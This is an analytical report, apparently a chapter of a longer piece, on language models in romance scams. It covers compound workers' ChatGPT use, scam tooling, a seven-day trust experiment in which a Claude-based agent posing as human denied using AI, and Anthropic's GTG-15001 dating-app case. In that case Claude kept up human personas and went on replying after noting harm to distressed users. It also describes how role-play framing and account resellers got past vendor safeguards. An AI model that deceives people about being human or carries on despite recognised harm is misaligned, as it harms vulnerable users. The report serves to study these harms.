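Both guards and debt keep workers in the compounds. Companies charge workers inflated prices for basic amenities, and billed one of Gressel and colleagues' interviewees for "breathing seaside air". Another interviewee said their family had paid $40,000 to get them out of Myanmar.

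The scammers' own records support these accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely originated in Cambodia and probably operated in or around Poipet. Its members used ChatGPT to track workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that offered free flights, meals and visas. Some of their conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances, and some people in compounds work there voluntarily. But managers kept the debt records for their own use and had no reason to invent debts to support survivors' accounts.

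### What operators used ChatGPT for

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked the insiders they interviewed about AI. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 said they reached it through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

At least three quarters of the 34 described these language tasks:

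- Polishing: the operator pastes in a rough draft and asks for a certain style, such as that of an upper-class professional.
- Translation: the model translates messages into and out of languages the operator doesn't speak, including Arabic, Spanish and Cantonese.
- Drafting: the operator pastes in the target's latest messages, or the whole chat, and asks for a reply.

In each case a person copied text between two windows, so human operators were still running the conversations with help from software. One interviewee who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Fewer than 35% of the 34 interviewees mentioned more automated methods, which were still being tried out. Some companies generated many versions of a first message, and some tested whether one operator could use a model to answer several targets at once.

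The survivor in Myanmar who posed as a beauty entrepreneur had a persona chosen to discourage questions, whereas Okindo could use ChatGPT to answer them. He posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer who had made money in cryptocurrency, and he targeted estate agents. When they asked about housing markets, he pasted their questions into ChatGPT and sent back credible answers. His bosses still supplied a script that set out the scam day by day over a week. A Burmese man whom scammers had forced into romance fraud in 2022 told Reuters that ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at once with poems.

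The researchers found these 34 people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. The result of 34 out of 34 is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT was common in the compounds they could reach, but weaker evidence about all 500 sites. The research company Graphika, observing from outside, found little generative AI in romance scams for its 2025 report and has seen increasing use since (le Roux, 2026, *Fauxmantic Overtures*). The two findings are compatible because a message translated by ChatGPT looks much like any other competently written message.

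### Software made for the job

By 2025 some scammers no longer had to copy and paste. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. C4ADS, the security nonprofit where Di Girolamo works, carried out the investigation with the Associated Press (AP).

KT Smart Translation puts 14 social media and messaging services into one program and translates chats in over 100 languages. It also stores the chats and can translate them into Chinese, so a supervisor can read what a worker wrote in Portuguese. One of its chatbots, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, stores facts the user enters about a profession and suggests replies in character.

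The other set, 007TG, included a program called SCRM Champion, which offered automated replies and suggested follow-ups. In 2024 its makers had advertised for an engineer to build a system that would show whether a colleague had already talked to a target. Businesses track customers in the same way, and in a compound it makes it easier for one worker to hand a target over to another. A companion program, CloudSeven, captured employees' screens at random and wrote reports on their behaviour. Its code could use more than 20 AI models and model providers. If one company closed an account, the user could switch to another model without changing software.

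Di Girolamo analysed code, advertising and company records, which show what the tools could do but not how often a compound used each feature. SCRM Champion's code was encrypted, so he could not determine which models it used. He also could not tell whether CloudSeven's screen monitoring used AI. The makers marketed both sets of tools to Chinese businesses expanding abroad, and the software has legitimate uses. 007TG shut down in December 2025, blaming hackers.

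Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar, used such software while posing as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. In AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), he said he typically chatted with more than 100 people at once and had four days to make each of them fall in love. Records he smuggled out showed about 50,000 targets in one month.

Most of the 50,000 people AP calls victims were probably targets who received a first message and little else. Assuming 16-hour shifts over a 30-day month, 50,000 people works out to a new person every 35 seconds, which is too fast for all of them to have been courted. The hundred simultaneous chats are more remarkable and go well beyond the small trials that Gressel and colleagues heard about.

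### What the model providers saw

The companies that run the models can also see this work, through the text that scammers enter. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them used AI in scams they already knew how to run, and most of their requests were simple, such as translation. This closely matches the interviews, which is reassuring because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses.

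One of the more inventive operations invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen accounts discussed investing, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence. The scammers had generated the entire discussion and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Others told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers had come to see as a sign of machine-written text.

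Date Bait, the fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men, automated more of the contact stage. OpenAI found that the agency's chatbot receptionist asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships. The scammers had departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team", and used ChatGPT to write daily reports on each target. The reports included a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final extraction.

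But Date Bait asked for money soon after contact, for things like a "VIP card" or a hotel deposit. Its chatbot had to keep a man interested only until human operators joined in on Telegram. That is much easier than maintaining a relationship for two months, so the case does not show that scammers had automated romance-baiting.

The Poipet network came closer to romance-baiting. Its members used dating personas to build trust and then introduced investments in cryptocurrency or gold. They also ran fake gambling sites and impersonated the police. OpenAI fits these scams into its ping, zing and sting pattern. For the ping, the scammers used ChatGPT to translate and write conversations. For the zing, they used romantic language, promised guaranteed returns and asked for secrecy. For the sting, they told people to pay activation fees or fictitious fines and send screenshots as proof. OpenAI does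 not describe a program that conducted a romance by itself.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that sold help to romance scammers. It gave them access to several models and advertised one of them, Anthropic's Claude, as the "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent one. Other models improved profile pictures. One user asked for a compliment to send to a potential victim. The bot talked to scammers rather than to their targets, so it was a writing aid and not conversational malware. Its messages were mostly in Chinese, and it supported scams aimed at the United States, Japan and Korea.

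The bot also makes the insiders' testimony about ChatGPT less reliable, because a worker using a reseller's chat window may not know which company's model produced the answer.

Providers can't track a scammer who switches to a competitor or an open-weight model. They also miss some scam activity on their own services. Anthropic found the Telegram bot through an outside researcher, OpenAI's Poipet investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp, and OpenAI banned three more accounts after AP shared its findings. These gaps affect OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. OpenAI can only count the scams it recognises, and a request to make a message sound warmer is hard to recognise as part of a scam.

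### Victims and losses

The evidence that scammers used language models is strong. The figures for victims and losses are much weaker, and they measure different things.

| Case | Observed | Victims or money |
|---|---|---|
| Date Bait | Requests to OpenAI's models | Hundreds of victims a month, inferred from scammers' messages |
| Poipet network | Requests to ChatGPT | Hundreds of targets and some losses of thousands of dollars, from scammers' messages |
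| Telegram bot | More than 10,000 monthly users | No figure |
| KT and 007TG | Code and advertising | Buyers took in tens of millions of dollars, from an analysis of cryptocurrency payments |

OpenAI opens its account of Date Bait by saying that the operation was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". In the section on impact, OpenAI says more cautiously that the scammers may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Many of those targets may not have been defrauded, and scammers who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate.

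The dollar amounts may also be wrong. OpenAI reproduces a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from one victim and converts this to $12,000. At more than 16,000 rupiah to the dollar, the correct figure is about $1,200.

The 10,000 people counted for the Telegram bot are its users, not its victims, and some may not have been scammers. A user could have written to hundreds of people or tried the bot only once. The figure of tens of millions of dollars in the last row comes from TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments. This is better evidence than a scammer's own claim, but it covers all the money the tools' buyers received, including whatever they would have stolen without AI.

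National fraud totals are even less informative about language models. Americans reported $12.5 billion in losses for 2024, according to Di Girolamo, while AP cites an FTC estimate for that year of nearly $200 billion, which includes unreported fraud. Both figures cover every kind of fraud, and reported losses were already $5.9 billion in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to AI.

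### Why people still did the trust work

Gressel and colleagues heard of bots that sent greetings until a target replied, but not of any company that had fully automated the trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were cheaper than API access to a language model.

The paper gives no figures for this comparison, but it is plausible. Okindo said that many people in his room used the free version of ChatGPT, so the company paid only for someone to copy and paste, and it barely paid them. Captive workers can also bring in ransom. A syndicate that replaced the worker whose family paid $40,000 would have lost that income.

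Gressel and colleagues expect full automation anyway. API prices were falling, and more people were learning to build agents. The handover also lets a company automate the trust stage without changing its extraction team. A syndicate that sees a rival increase its profits this way has a reason to copy it. Finally, software can run from anywhere, without a building full of workers for police to raid.

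The argument about raids is weaker than it looks, because some syndicates responded to police pressure by moving. AP reported at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in the autumn of 2025. The argument about cost is better, but the interviews may already be out of date on this point. Gressel and colleagues presented their paper at a security conference in August 2026, but the interviews ended in 2025, and model prices are the part of their account most likely to have changed.

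The paper is also inconsistent about how far automation will go. It calls full automation inevitable, yet predicts that people will keep handling the extraction stage. The second prediction has better support. Extraction is short, a mistake can waste weeks of work, and someone has to run the fake platform and launder the money. Insiders consistently said it was too important to automate. Only about 13% of the staff do this and other senior work, so a company could keep all of them and still automate most of its labour.

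That would require a model to win a stranger's trust about as well as a human operator can. The same researchers tested this in a seven-day experiment.

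## A seven-day test of a language model against human operators

In early 2025, Gressel and colleagues had volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with a person and a language model agent. The volunteers believed both were people. On the last day, each partner asked them to install an app, and 46% did so for the agent, compared with 18% for the person. Those percentages became the study's headline result, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence that the volunteers trusted the agent more.

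### The set-up

The researchers enrolled 32 people from one university's community and its wider networks, but ten withdrew. The remaining 14 women and 8 men came from 12 countries, and most had a degree. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. They banned calls, voice notes and pictures, so participants could not resolve doubts about a partner by hearing their voice.

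An ethics board approved the deception. Staff checked the chats twice a day for signs of distress, and at the end they told the participants the truth and let them delete their data.

Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but they offered friendship instead of romance. The agent posed as someone of the opposite sex to the participant, either a freelance software engineer from Mumbai or a social media consultant from Delhi. The human partners had similar personas. Conversations began with food, work and hobbies, then became more personal. On the fourth day the agent pretended to be ill to win sympathy.

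University employees played the human partner as part of their jobs, after six hours of training. The paper says they lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, although Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, calls the human partner an expert in romance scams.

### What the agent added to the model

A language model alone would soon have been recognizable as a bot, for example because it replies instantly and never writes first, so the researchers built software around two commercial models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the background work.

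To give the agent a memory, GPT-4o summarised each day's chat, and Claude received the summaries along with the most recent messages. If someone mentioned a job interview on Monday, the agent could ask about it on Thursday. Another part of the software broke up long replies, made them less polished and delayed them, sometimes by minutes. It also kept the agent from starting conversations at night. After a long silence, a model judged whether the participant had said goodbye for the day. If not, the agent sent a short message to restart the conversation.

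The agent's memory sometimes failed. It forgot one participant's name and, another time, introduced itself again. Participants accepted its apologies for being forgetful. One woman became suspicious because the replies were so caring, and asked the agent whether it was using AI to write them. It said it was typing between work projects, and she ended up convinced that she was talking to a developer who missed his parents. Epstein had explained away Ivana's odd letters in much the same way, but he had to think of the excuse himself.

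According to Greenberg, only one participant worked out unaided that a partner was a machine.

### The trust scores

Before learning about the agent, participants rated their trust in both partners by scoring a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The agent averaged 3.78 and the human 3.31. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

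| Scale | What a typical statement was about | p |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | The partner would want to listen | 0.004 |
| Connection | The chats made me feel less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | The partner would keep promises | 0.076 |
| Trust online | I was comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

The agent scored higher on all four scales, but the differences in reliableness and online trust were not statistically significant. Its lead was clearest on listening and companionship. Someone about to send money also has to believe that the other person keeps promises, and the evidence that the agent inspired this belief is weaker. The overall score therefore partly measures how much people enjoyed the agent's company.

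The size of the lead is also uncertain, since the p-value implies that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Still, this is decent evidence that the agent won more trust than these particular human partners. The paper does not report how many people served as human partners. If there were only two or three, the result depends heavily on how likeable they were.

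### Who got the messages

Gressel and colleagues think the agent did well because it seemed attentive and kept seeking conversation. One participant called its company "almost addictive". As further evidence, they report that participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, "a factor of nearly 2x more" than to the human.

These numbers don't match. Someone who sends 70% of their messages to one partner sends that partner 2.3 times as many as the other, and at 80% the ratio is four. "Nearly 2x" would mean a share of about 65%. If "2x more" means three times as many, the share is 75%, which fits, but few readers would take it that way. Greenberg gives the share as 80% of all messages, so the paper's wording probably understates the gap.

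A large gap in messages doesn't necessarily mean that people preferred the agent. It replied in short bursts, which encourage short answers, and wrote again when a chat went quiet. A syndicate's agent could do the same, so this is an advantage of automation, but it doesn't show that the model's messages were better than a person's.

### Why 20 of 22 could pick out the AI afterwards

After the ratings, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI and asked the participants which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. If they had all guessed at random, about 11 would have been expected to be right, and the chance of 20 or more correct answers would have been about 1 in 17,000.

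Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it is known. They suggest that participants recalled oddities they had excused at the time and now took them as signs of a machine. Gressel told Greenberg that scam victims react the same way when they learn the truth.

Participants correctly identified the AI before the researchers said which partner it was. Hindsight bias can explain why the answer felt obvious to them, but it can't explain their accuracy, because a human partner's slips could have looked just as suspicious in retrospect. The agent must have left real clues, such as its broad knowledge and constant niceness.

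The question was also much easier after the week, because participants knew that one of their two partners was a program and only had to decide which seemed more like one. During the week, they had no particular reason to suspect that a friendly person was a program. The students who saw through Huber and colleagues' "Anna" had also been watching for a program, though Anna was a far worse chatbot.

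### Testing 46% against 18%

The percentages correspond to 10 and 4 of the 22 participants. Ten out of 22 is 45.45%, so the 46% probably comes from rounding twice. The paper calls the agent's compliance rate significantly higher but doesn't name a statistical test.

The same 22 people met both partners, so the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test is the standard choice for yes-or-no results. A participant who installed both apps, or neither, doesn't help to show which partner was more persuasive, so the test uses only those who installed exactly one. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have picked the agent's app as the human's, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how surprising the actual split would be:

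p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

n is the number of people who installed only one app, k is the size of the smaller of the two groups, and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, then six people installed only the agent's app and nobody installed only the human's. If either app were equally likely to be the one installed, the chance that all six would install the agent's is 1/64. A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme result in which all six install the human's, so p is 1/32, or 0.031. If instead nobody installed both apps, the split is 10 to 4 and p is 0.18.

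The paper doesn't say how many people installed both, so there are five possibilities:

| Installed both | Only the agent's | Only the human's | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.146 | 0.092 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.180 | 0.118 |

The last column shows the mid-p version of the test because the exact test is overcautious in small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) recommend this version, which gives half weight to the observed result, in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They show the difference with a medical study of 21 children that has the same 7-to-1 split as the second row.

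So the result is significant in one of the five cases by the exact test and in two by the mid-p test, but the cases aren't equally likely. If installing one app were independent of installing the other, about two people would have installed both. Some people agree to requests more readily than others, which would raise that number, so three or four is quite possible. The researchers could show which case applies by reporting how many people installed both apps.

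The sample was also too small for a dependable answer. Fagerland and colleagues calculated that detecting a gap of 25 percentage points 80% of the time takes roughly 49 people with the exact test, or 43 with the mid-p test. These figures are averages over many scenarios, and Fagerland and colleagues warn against using them to plan a study. With 22 people, a real gap of that size would have produced a significant result less than half the time.

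The two partners may still have differed in persuasiveness. Even if nobody installed both apps, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 points in the human's favour to 59 in the agent's. The data are therefore weak evidence of how much better the agent was, but good evidence that it was not much worse than a briefly trained person, which may be enough for a syndicate deciding whether to replace its junior staff.

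The press and other researchers have mostly repeated the percentages without mentioning this uncertainty. Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, reported the result to an audience of accountants under a web headline that called bots "2.5x more effective". The ratio would have been 1.8 if one fewer person had installed the agent's app and one more had installed the human's. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, cites the percentages as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators.

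### Two different requests

The agent and the human made different requests. The human partner recommended a puzzle app. The agent mentioned on the fifth day that it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to download and review it. People may review an app as a favour to a friend when they wouldn't bother with a game, so this difference could explain some of the gap.

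The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests from both partners would have made participants suspicious. That is a good reason for using two apps, but not for always giving the same one to the agent. Swapping the apps and pretexts for half the participants would have cancelled out any difference between the requests.

Both requests were also easier to grant than a stranger's would be, because the partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a university's implicit assurance that the app was safe. But the study's rules banned sending links, and the agent's request included a shortened link, which might have put a careful participant off. It is hard to know which effect was larger, and both make the 46% a poor estimate of what would happen outside the study.

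### Other limits and the researchers' replies

Gressel and colleagues are open about most of the remaining problems, and their answers vary in strength.

The researchers concede that their human operators probably did worse than a real syndicate would. This matters most for the headline result, because the experiment did not compare the agent with actual scammers. But it may be less of a problem than it sounds, because many workers in scam compounds are beginners too. The agent might well match a new recruit but do worse than someone with a year's experience, though nobody has tested this.

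Participants had to chat every day, whereas a real target can stop answering. The researchers accept that they therefore can't judge the contact stage, when many targets drop out, but they note that participants often chatted for longer than required. The paper attributes the ten withdrawals to "non-study reasons" in one place and to time commitment or interest in another. Any loss of interest in the conversations matters, because scammers lose targets the same way. If everyone who enrolled is counted, and nobody who withdrew installed an app, the compliance rates fall to 31% and 13%. The p-values in the table stay the same, because people who installed neither app don't affect the test.

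The task was to install a free app from an official store. The researchers chose it because scammers get victims to install fake investment platforms, so it sensibly imitates the first step in the extraction stage. They say their rates reflect "functional trust rather than predicted financial loss", and the results don't show that anyone would have gone on to deposit their savings.

The researchers argue that real victims might be easier to fool because university volunteers know more about technology than typical targets. This is plausible for spotting an AI but less convincing for compliance, since people who are comfortable with technology may install apps without much thought.

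A week is short for a scam that can last months, and the agent's memory lapses might have piled up in a longer test. The researchers reply that the trust stage only has to last until senior staff take over. The experience of Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who told AP about his time in Myanmar, supports this, since he had just four days to win over each target.

Anthropic raised a different objection, telling Greenberg that the Claude model in the study was no longer available and that the newer Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers answered that this figure probably covers whole scams, including the request for money, whereas their agent only made friendly conversation. Neither point affects the comparison between the agent and the human partners.

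The paper's abstract says that the agent won greater trust and compliance, but the evidence better supports the more cautious claim in its conclusion that language models "may match humans in building emotional trust".

### Related experiments in 2026

The main figures were the same in the conference version of the paper, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with people since the paper first came out in December 2025. The closest independent test is a larger experiment on friendship, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). German university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a partner. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by other students or by PaLM 2, an older Google model.

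The main comparison involved 322 students who all believed their partner was human. They rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles. When the questions were personal, students who read the model's answers felt closer to their partner than those who read human answers (4.48 against 3.85, p = 0.028). With small talk, students who read human answers felt closer, but not significantly (4.33 against 3.82). Across both kinds of conversation, there was practically no gap between the model and the humans.

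This is useful support, partly because the researchers had publicly predicted the opposite before collecting data. It also suggests that self-disclosure explains the model's advantage, which can't have come from good listening because its answers were written in advance. Those answers contained more about feelings, relationships and the invented speaker's own life, and students felt closer to partners who revealed more. Gressel and colleagues' agent both responded to what people said and told them about its made-up past.

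Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a real-money game in which students could give some of their money to the partner. Nearly half gave the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups, so the researchers dropped the measure. Both experiments therefore provide much better evidence about how people felt than about what they would risk.

Insiders had named cost as the main obstacle to automating the trust stage. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, December 2026) tested romance-scam agents in a synthetic online environment. The safeguards of the leading commercial models held up, and very small models were not capable enough to run a scam on their own. Medium-sized open-weight models could, and they cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. If that holds outside the simulation, trafficked workers are no longer the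 cheaper option, but a synthetic environment can't show whether a real person would trust the agent.

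## A network of dating apps run on language models, 2026

By the time Gressel and colleagues presented their experiment, people who had not volunteered were already chatting with language models that posed as humans. In September 2026 Anthropic described a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps for American users. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but Anthropic's model Claude played about three quarters of the profiles.

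Anthropic calls the case GTG-15001, from its internal numbering of groups that misuse AI. The studio used Claude to build the apps and to hold the conversations. The apps count as conversational malware because the personas wrote to their targets directly, which the Telegram bot of 2025 did not do.

### How much the personas wrote

In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who had chatted with them, and about 2.36 million messages from Claude. The averages are

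2,360,000 / 25,000 ≈ 94 messages per person

2,360,000 / 4,700 ≈ 502 messages per persona

Both are upper limits, because the counts of people and personas are minimums. They work out to fewer than seven messages a day per person and about 36 per persona.

An average near 94 messages means that some people received far more than a greeting and a few lines of flirting, but it doesn't show how many did. If 1,000 heavy users had received 1,500 messages each, to use invented numbers, the other 24,000 people would have received only about 36 each. The average is also a poor guide to the length of any one conversation, because a person could match with several personas. Someone who got 94 messages from six personas would have averaged about 16 from each.

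A human workforce could have sent the network's total of roughly 169,000 messages a day. The scam division in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues mapped had about 260 people making contact and building trust. Each would have had to send 650 messages a day, or about one every 90 seconds over a 16-hour shift. The studio's main advantage over a compound was probably that it didn't have to house, guard and supervise that many people. Anthropic does not report what the studio paid to use the model, so the saving is unknown.

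The figure of 25,000 counts everyone who chatted, whether or not they paid or lost anything, as the journalist 林 (2026) points out in *AI交友App詐騙*, written for readers in Taiwan. Without the number who bought something, nobody can calculate a compliance rate. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports the case alongside FBI data on romance scams, in which losses rose 38% in a year to nearly $1 billion. That total covers romance scams of every kind in the previous year, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 25,000 bought something.

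### Users, personas and gig workers

Users of these apps swiped through profiles and messaged their matches. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, which users could refill by buying coins in the app.

Claude ran the personas without a person approving each reply. The studio instructed it never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software faked likes and profile visits and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

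The studio also recruited gig workers and put their profiles in the same feed. When a match wrote to a worker, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio paid workers for each message, video call and "follow-back", which meant following a user's social media account in return.

A worker's tap overrode any reply Claude was producing for the same chat. Claude was therefore apparently set up to reply from the workers' accounts too, so a real person's profile could send messages that person had never seen.

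Anthropic says the feed showed roughly three personas for every real person but doesn't say how many workers there were. If every profile appeared equally often, 4,700 personas would imply almost 1,600 workers. The true number could be much lower, because the app could have shown the same workers repeatedly. Still, the operation may have paid more people than the Myanmar division employed, though for much smaller jobs.

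### Why the studio still needed people

Claude could write as a persona for weeks, but it could not appear on a live video call or follow a user back from a real person's social media account. Users with doubts are likely to ask for both. The lack of phone calls had made Epstein uneasy about "Ivana". When no worker was available, the studio's software could play a recorded video, but a recording can't answer questions.

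A few real people could also make the whole app seem honest. Suppose an app picks each user's matches at random from a feed with three personas for every worker. The chance that at least one of k matches is a real person is

1 − 0.75ᵏ

which is 76% for five matches and 94% for ten. A user who has a live call with one match out of ten has good evidence that this person exists. The call is no evidence about the other nine, but it would be natural to stop worrying about them. *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes the workers as a point of verification behind a large number of AI identities.

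The video call is weak evidence even about the person on the screen. It shows that someone took part in the call, as 林 notes, but not who writes the messages or whether the caller wants to date anyone. On these apps, the caller was paid a fee.

Date Bait had also combined people with automation, which OpenAI called "unusual", according to the trade site DatingNews. Human operators in that scam and in the compounds were responsible for getting the money. The dating apps' workers were responsible for settling doubts, while the billing system took the money without anyone asking for it.

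### Role-play as cover for fraud

A developer who builds an app on a language model gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it receives with each conversation. According to Anthropic, the studio's system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Anthropic says this was because Claude could not see the charging or the deception from inside any exchange.

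A dating app character might write that she has just finished a shift at a bakery and ask about the user's day. This is entertainment if the app presents its characters as fictional, but a lie that helps sell coins if the app advertises that everyone on it is human. The model may receive and produce identical text in both cases, because the difference is in the advertising and the price list.

A design that keeps people chatting would not have exposed the studio as dishonest either, because honest companion apps also have a commercial reason to want long conversations. Minh Luong, who develops the role-play app OpenCharacter, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that "all the incentives are there" to design apps that people spend more time on.

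In July, Yisroel Mirsky, a computer scientist at Ben-Gurion University, had told Greenberg about a similar weakness. If a language model only builds trust and a human scammer takes over at the end, Mirsky said, the scam "completely bypasses any vendor safeguards". The studio didn't need the human scammer, since an app that charges for messages looks like a normal business. But "completely" is too strong, because Anthropic eventually found the operation and banned its accounts.

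Anthropic's explanation accounts for the charging better than for the deception. The system prompt told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, but that alone proves little, since people who enjoy role-play may also want a character who never breaks the illusion. However, the studio was tracking users who suspected a bot, and some of them had presumably said so in the chat. Someone who has knowingly chosen an AI companion has little reason to ask seriously whether it is a person. A sincere question is therefore a sign that the user may not know, and Claude should respond by disclosing that it is an AI, whatever the developer's instructions are. Anthropic does not report how often users asked or what Claude told them, which would be the most useful information for judging how badly its safeguards failed.

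In a small number of the sampled cases, Claude had enough information to recognise that something was wrong, and it identified the harm in the reasoning it wrote before replying. Some of the users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude did not refuse and continued to reply in persona.

A person in acute distress needs to know that the sympathetic stranger is a program, even if the app is honest about everything else, so a missing price list can't explain these cases. Anthropic doesn't give the sample size or the number of such cases, or specify whether Claude, in its reasoning, recognized a fraud or only a vulnerable user. If it recognized a fraud, the role-play had failed to hide the scheme and Claude went along with it anyway, which would be considerably worse.

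The report as a whole covers misuse of Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but Anthropic does not say which were used for the personas.

### Compared with Ashley Madison

Like Ashley Madison, the studio made up people for its users to talk to and charged the users to keep talking.

| | Ashley Madison | GTG-15001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who deceived | The site's owner, which also had real female members | The app studio, which filled the feed with personas and paid workers |
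| How replies were made | Bots picked from 29 opening lines and a few longer ones | Claude composed new replies; another model drafted options for workers |
| Where people came in | Staff built profiles; an "affiliate" took over some customers | Workers made video calls and followed users back |
| How money was taken | Men bought credits to answer a message | Users bought coins when their allowance ran out |
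| How it was discovered | A hack in 2015 exposed emails and code | Anthropic investigated the use of its own model |

Ashley Madison's bots went silent once a man had paid, and they had so few lines that they could hardly have kept talking. Claude could keep a conversation going, which let the studio continue charging. AmoLatina also charged for long correspondence, but according to ICIJ's sources, human operators did much of the writing. A language model did most of the writing in the studio's apps.

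The odds of meeting someone were also worse on the newer apps. An Ashley Madison analyst estimated that about 35% of the women a paying man wrote to were bots. In the feed Anthropic describes, 75% of profiles were personas and the rest belonged to people who were there to work, so apparently no match was another customer looking for a date.

Ashley Madison reached far more people than this network and had many more fake profiles. Its bots had sent mail to about 20 million men by 2015, while Anthropic counted 25,000 people in two weeks. Deceiving people on a large scale didn't require a language model when a line or two per person was enough.

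The hackers published company emails about revenue, including the fall in Canadian sales while the bots were off. Anthropic could see conversations but reports no revenue figures for the studio. The closest equivalent to the Canadian evidence would be a comparison of the studio's revenue before and after it lost access to Claude, which only the studio and the companies that handled its payments could provide.

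### One company's view of its own product

Everything known about how the apps worked comes from Anthropic. The day after Anthropic's report came out, *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (凤凰网科技, 2026), by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, stressed that no third party had verified the findings. It also noted that Anthropic had not named the studio, given the users' losses or ages, or said whether anyone had gone to the police.

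Anthropic saw more of the operation than a model provider usually would. It cites the studio's developer documentation, which it probably saw because the studio was using Claude to write the software. This would explain how it knows about the workers' pay and the tracking of suspicious users, neither of which would appear in a chat. Its account is also more believable because much of it is embarrassing, and a company trying to look good would have left out the users in distress. Anthropic published ten of the apps' brand names and some of the internet addresses behind them, so outside researchers can check parts of the account.

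The case is not evidence of how common such apps are, because Anthropic chose it for a collection of its most notable and novel cases. 虎嗅网 rightly warns against assuming that other dating or companion apps work the same way.

The studio designed the apps to get past Apple's and Google's store reviews, and Anthropic passed the details to both companies. Neither Anthropic's report nor the coverage by KSL and Phoenix includes a response from Apple, Google or the studio. Robert Bohls, the FBI agent KSL interviewed, spoke about romance scams in general and did not confirm anything about these apps.

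AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple also removed 19 apps with hidden deepfake tools after an outside investigation uncovered a different network. By 12 January 2027, Apple will also require an 18+ rating for dating apps and for AI companions that offer romantic or sexual interactions, according to Tech Times' *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). The rating may keep children away from such apps, but it won't help adults find out whether a match is a person.

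Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in October that Claude "can never be your manager or your therapist or your partner", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends*. The studio's users couldn't act on that warning the way someone considering an AI companion could, because they thought they had chosen a dating app with people on it.

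Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the studio, including employees' accounts and many throwaway ones. The studio had obtained access through resellers in China that supplied and rotated accounts. Its apps already used other companies' models for smaller jobs, so it could probably have moved the personas to another model without much rebuilding. Anthropic also shared its findings with those companies, but it does not report whether the apps kept running.

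## Why people complied

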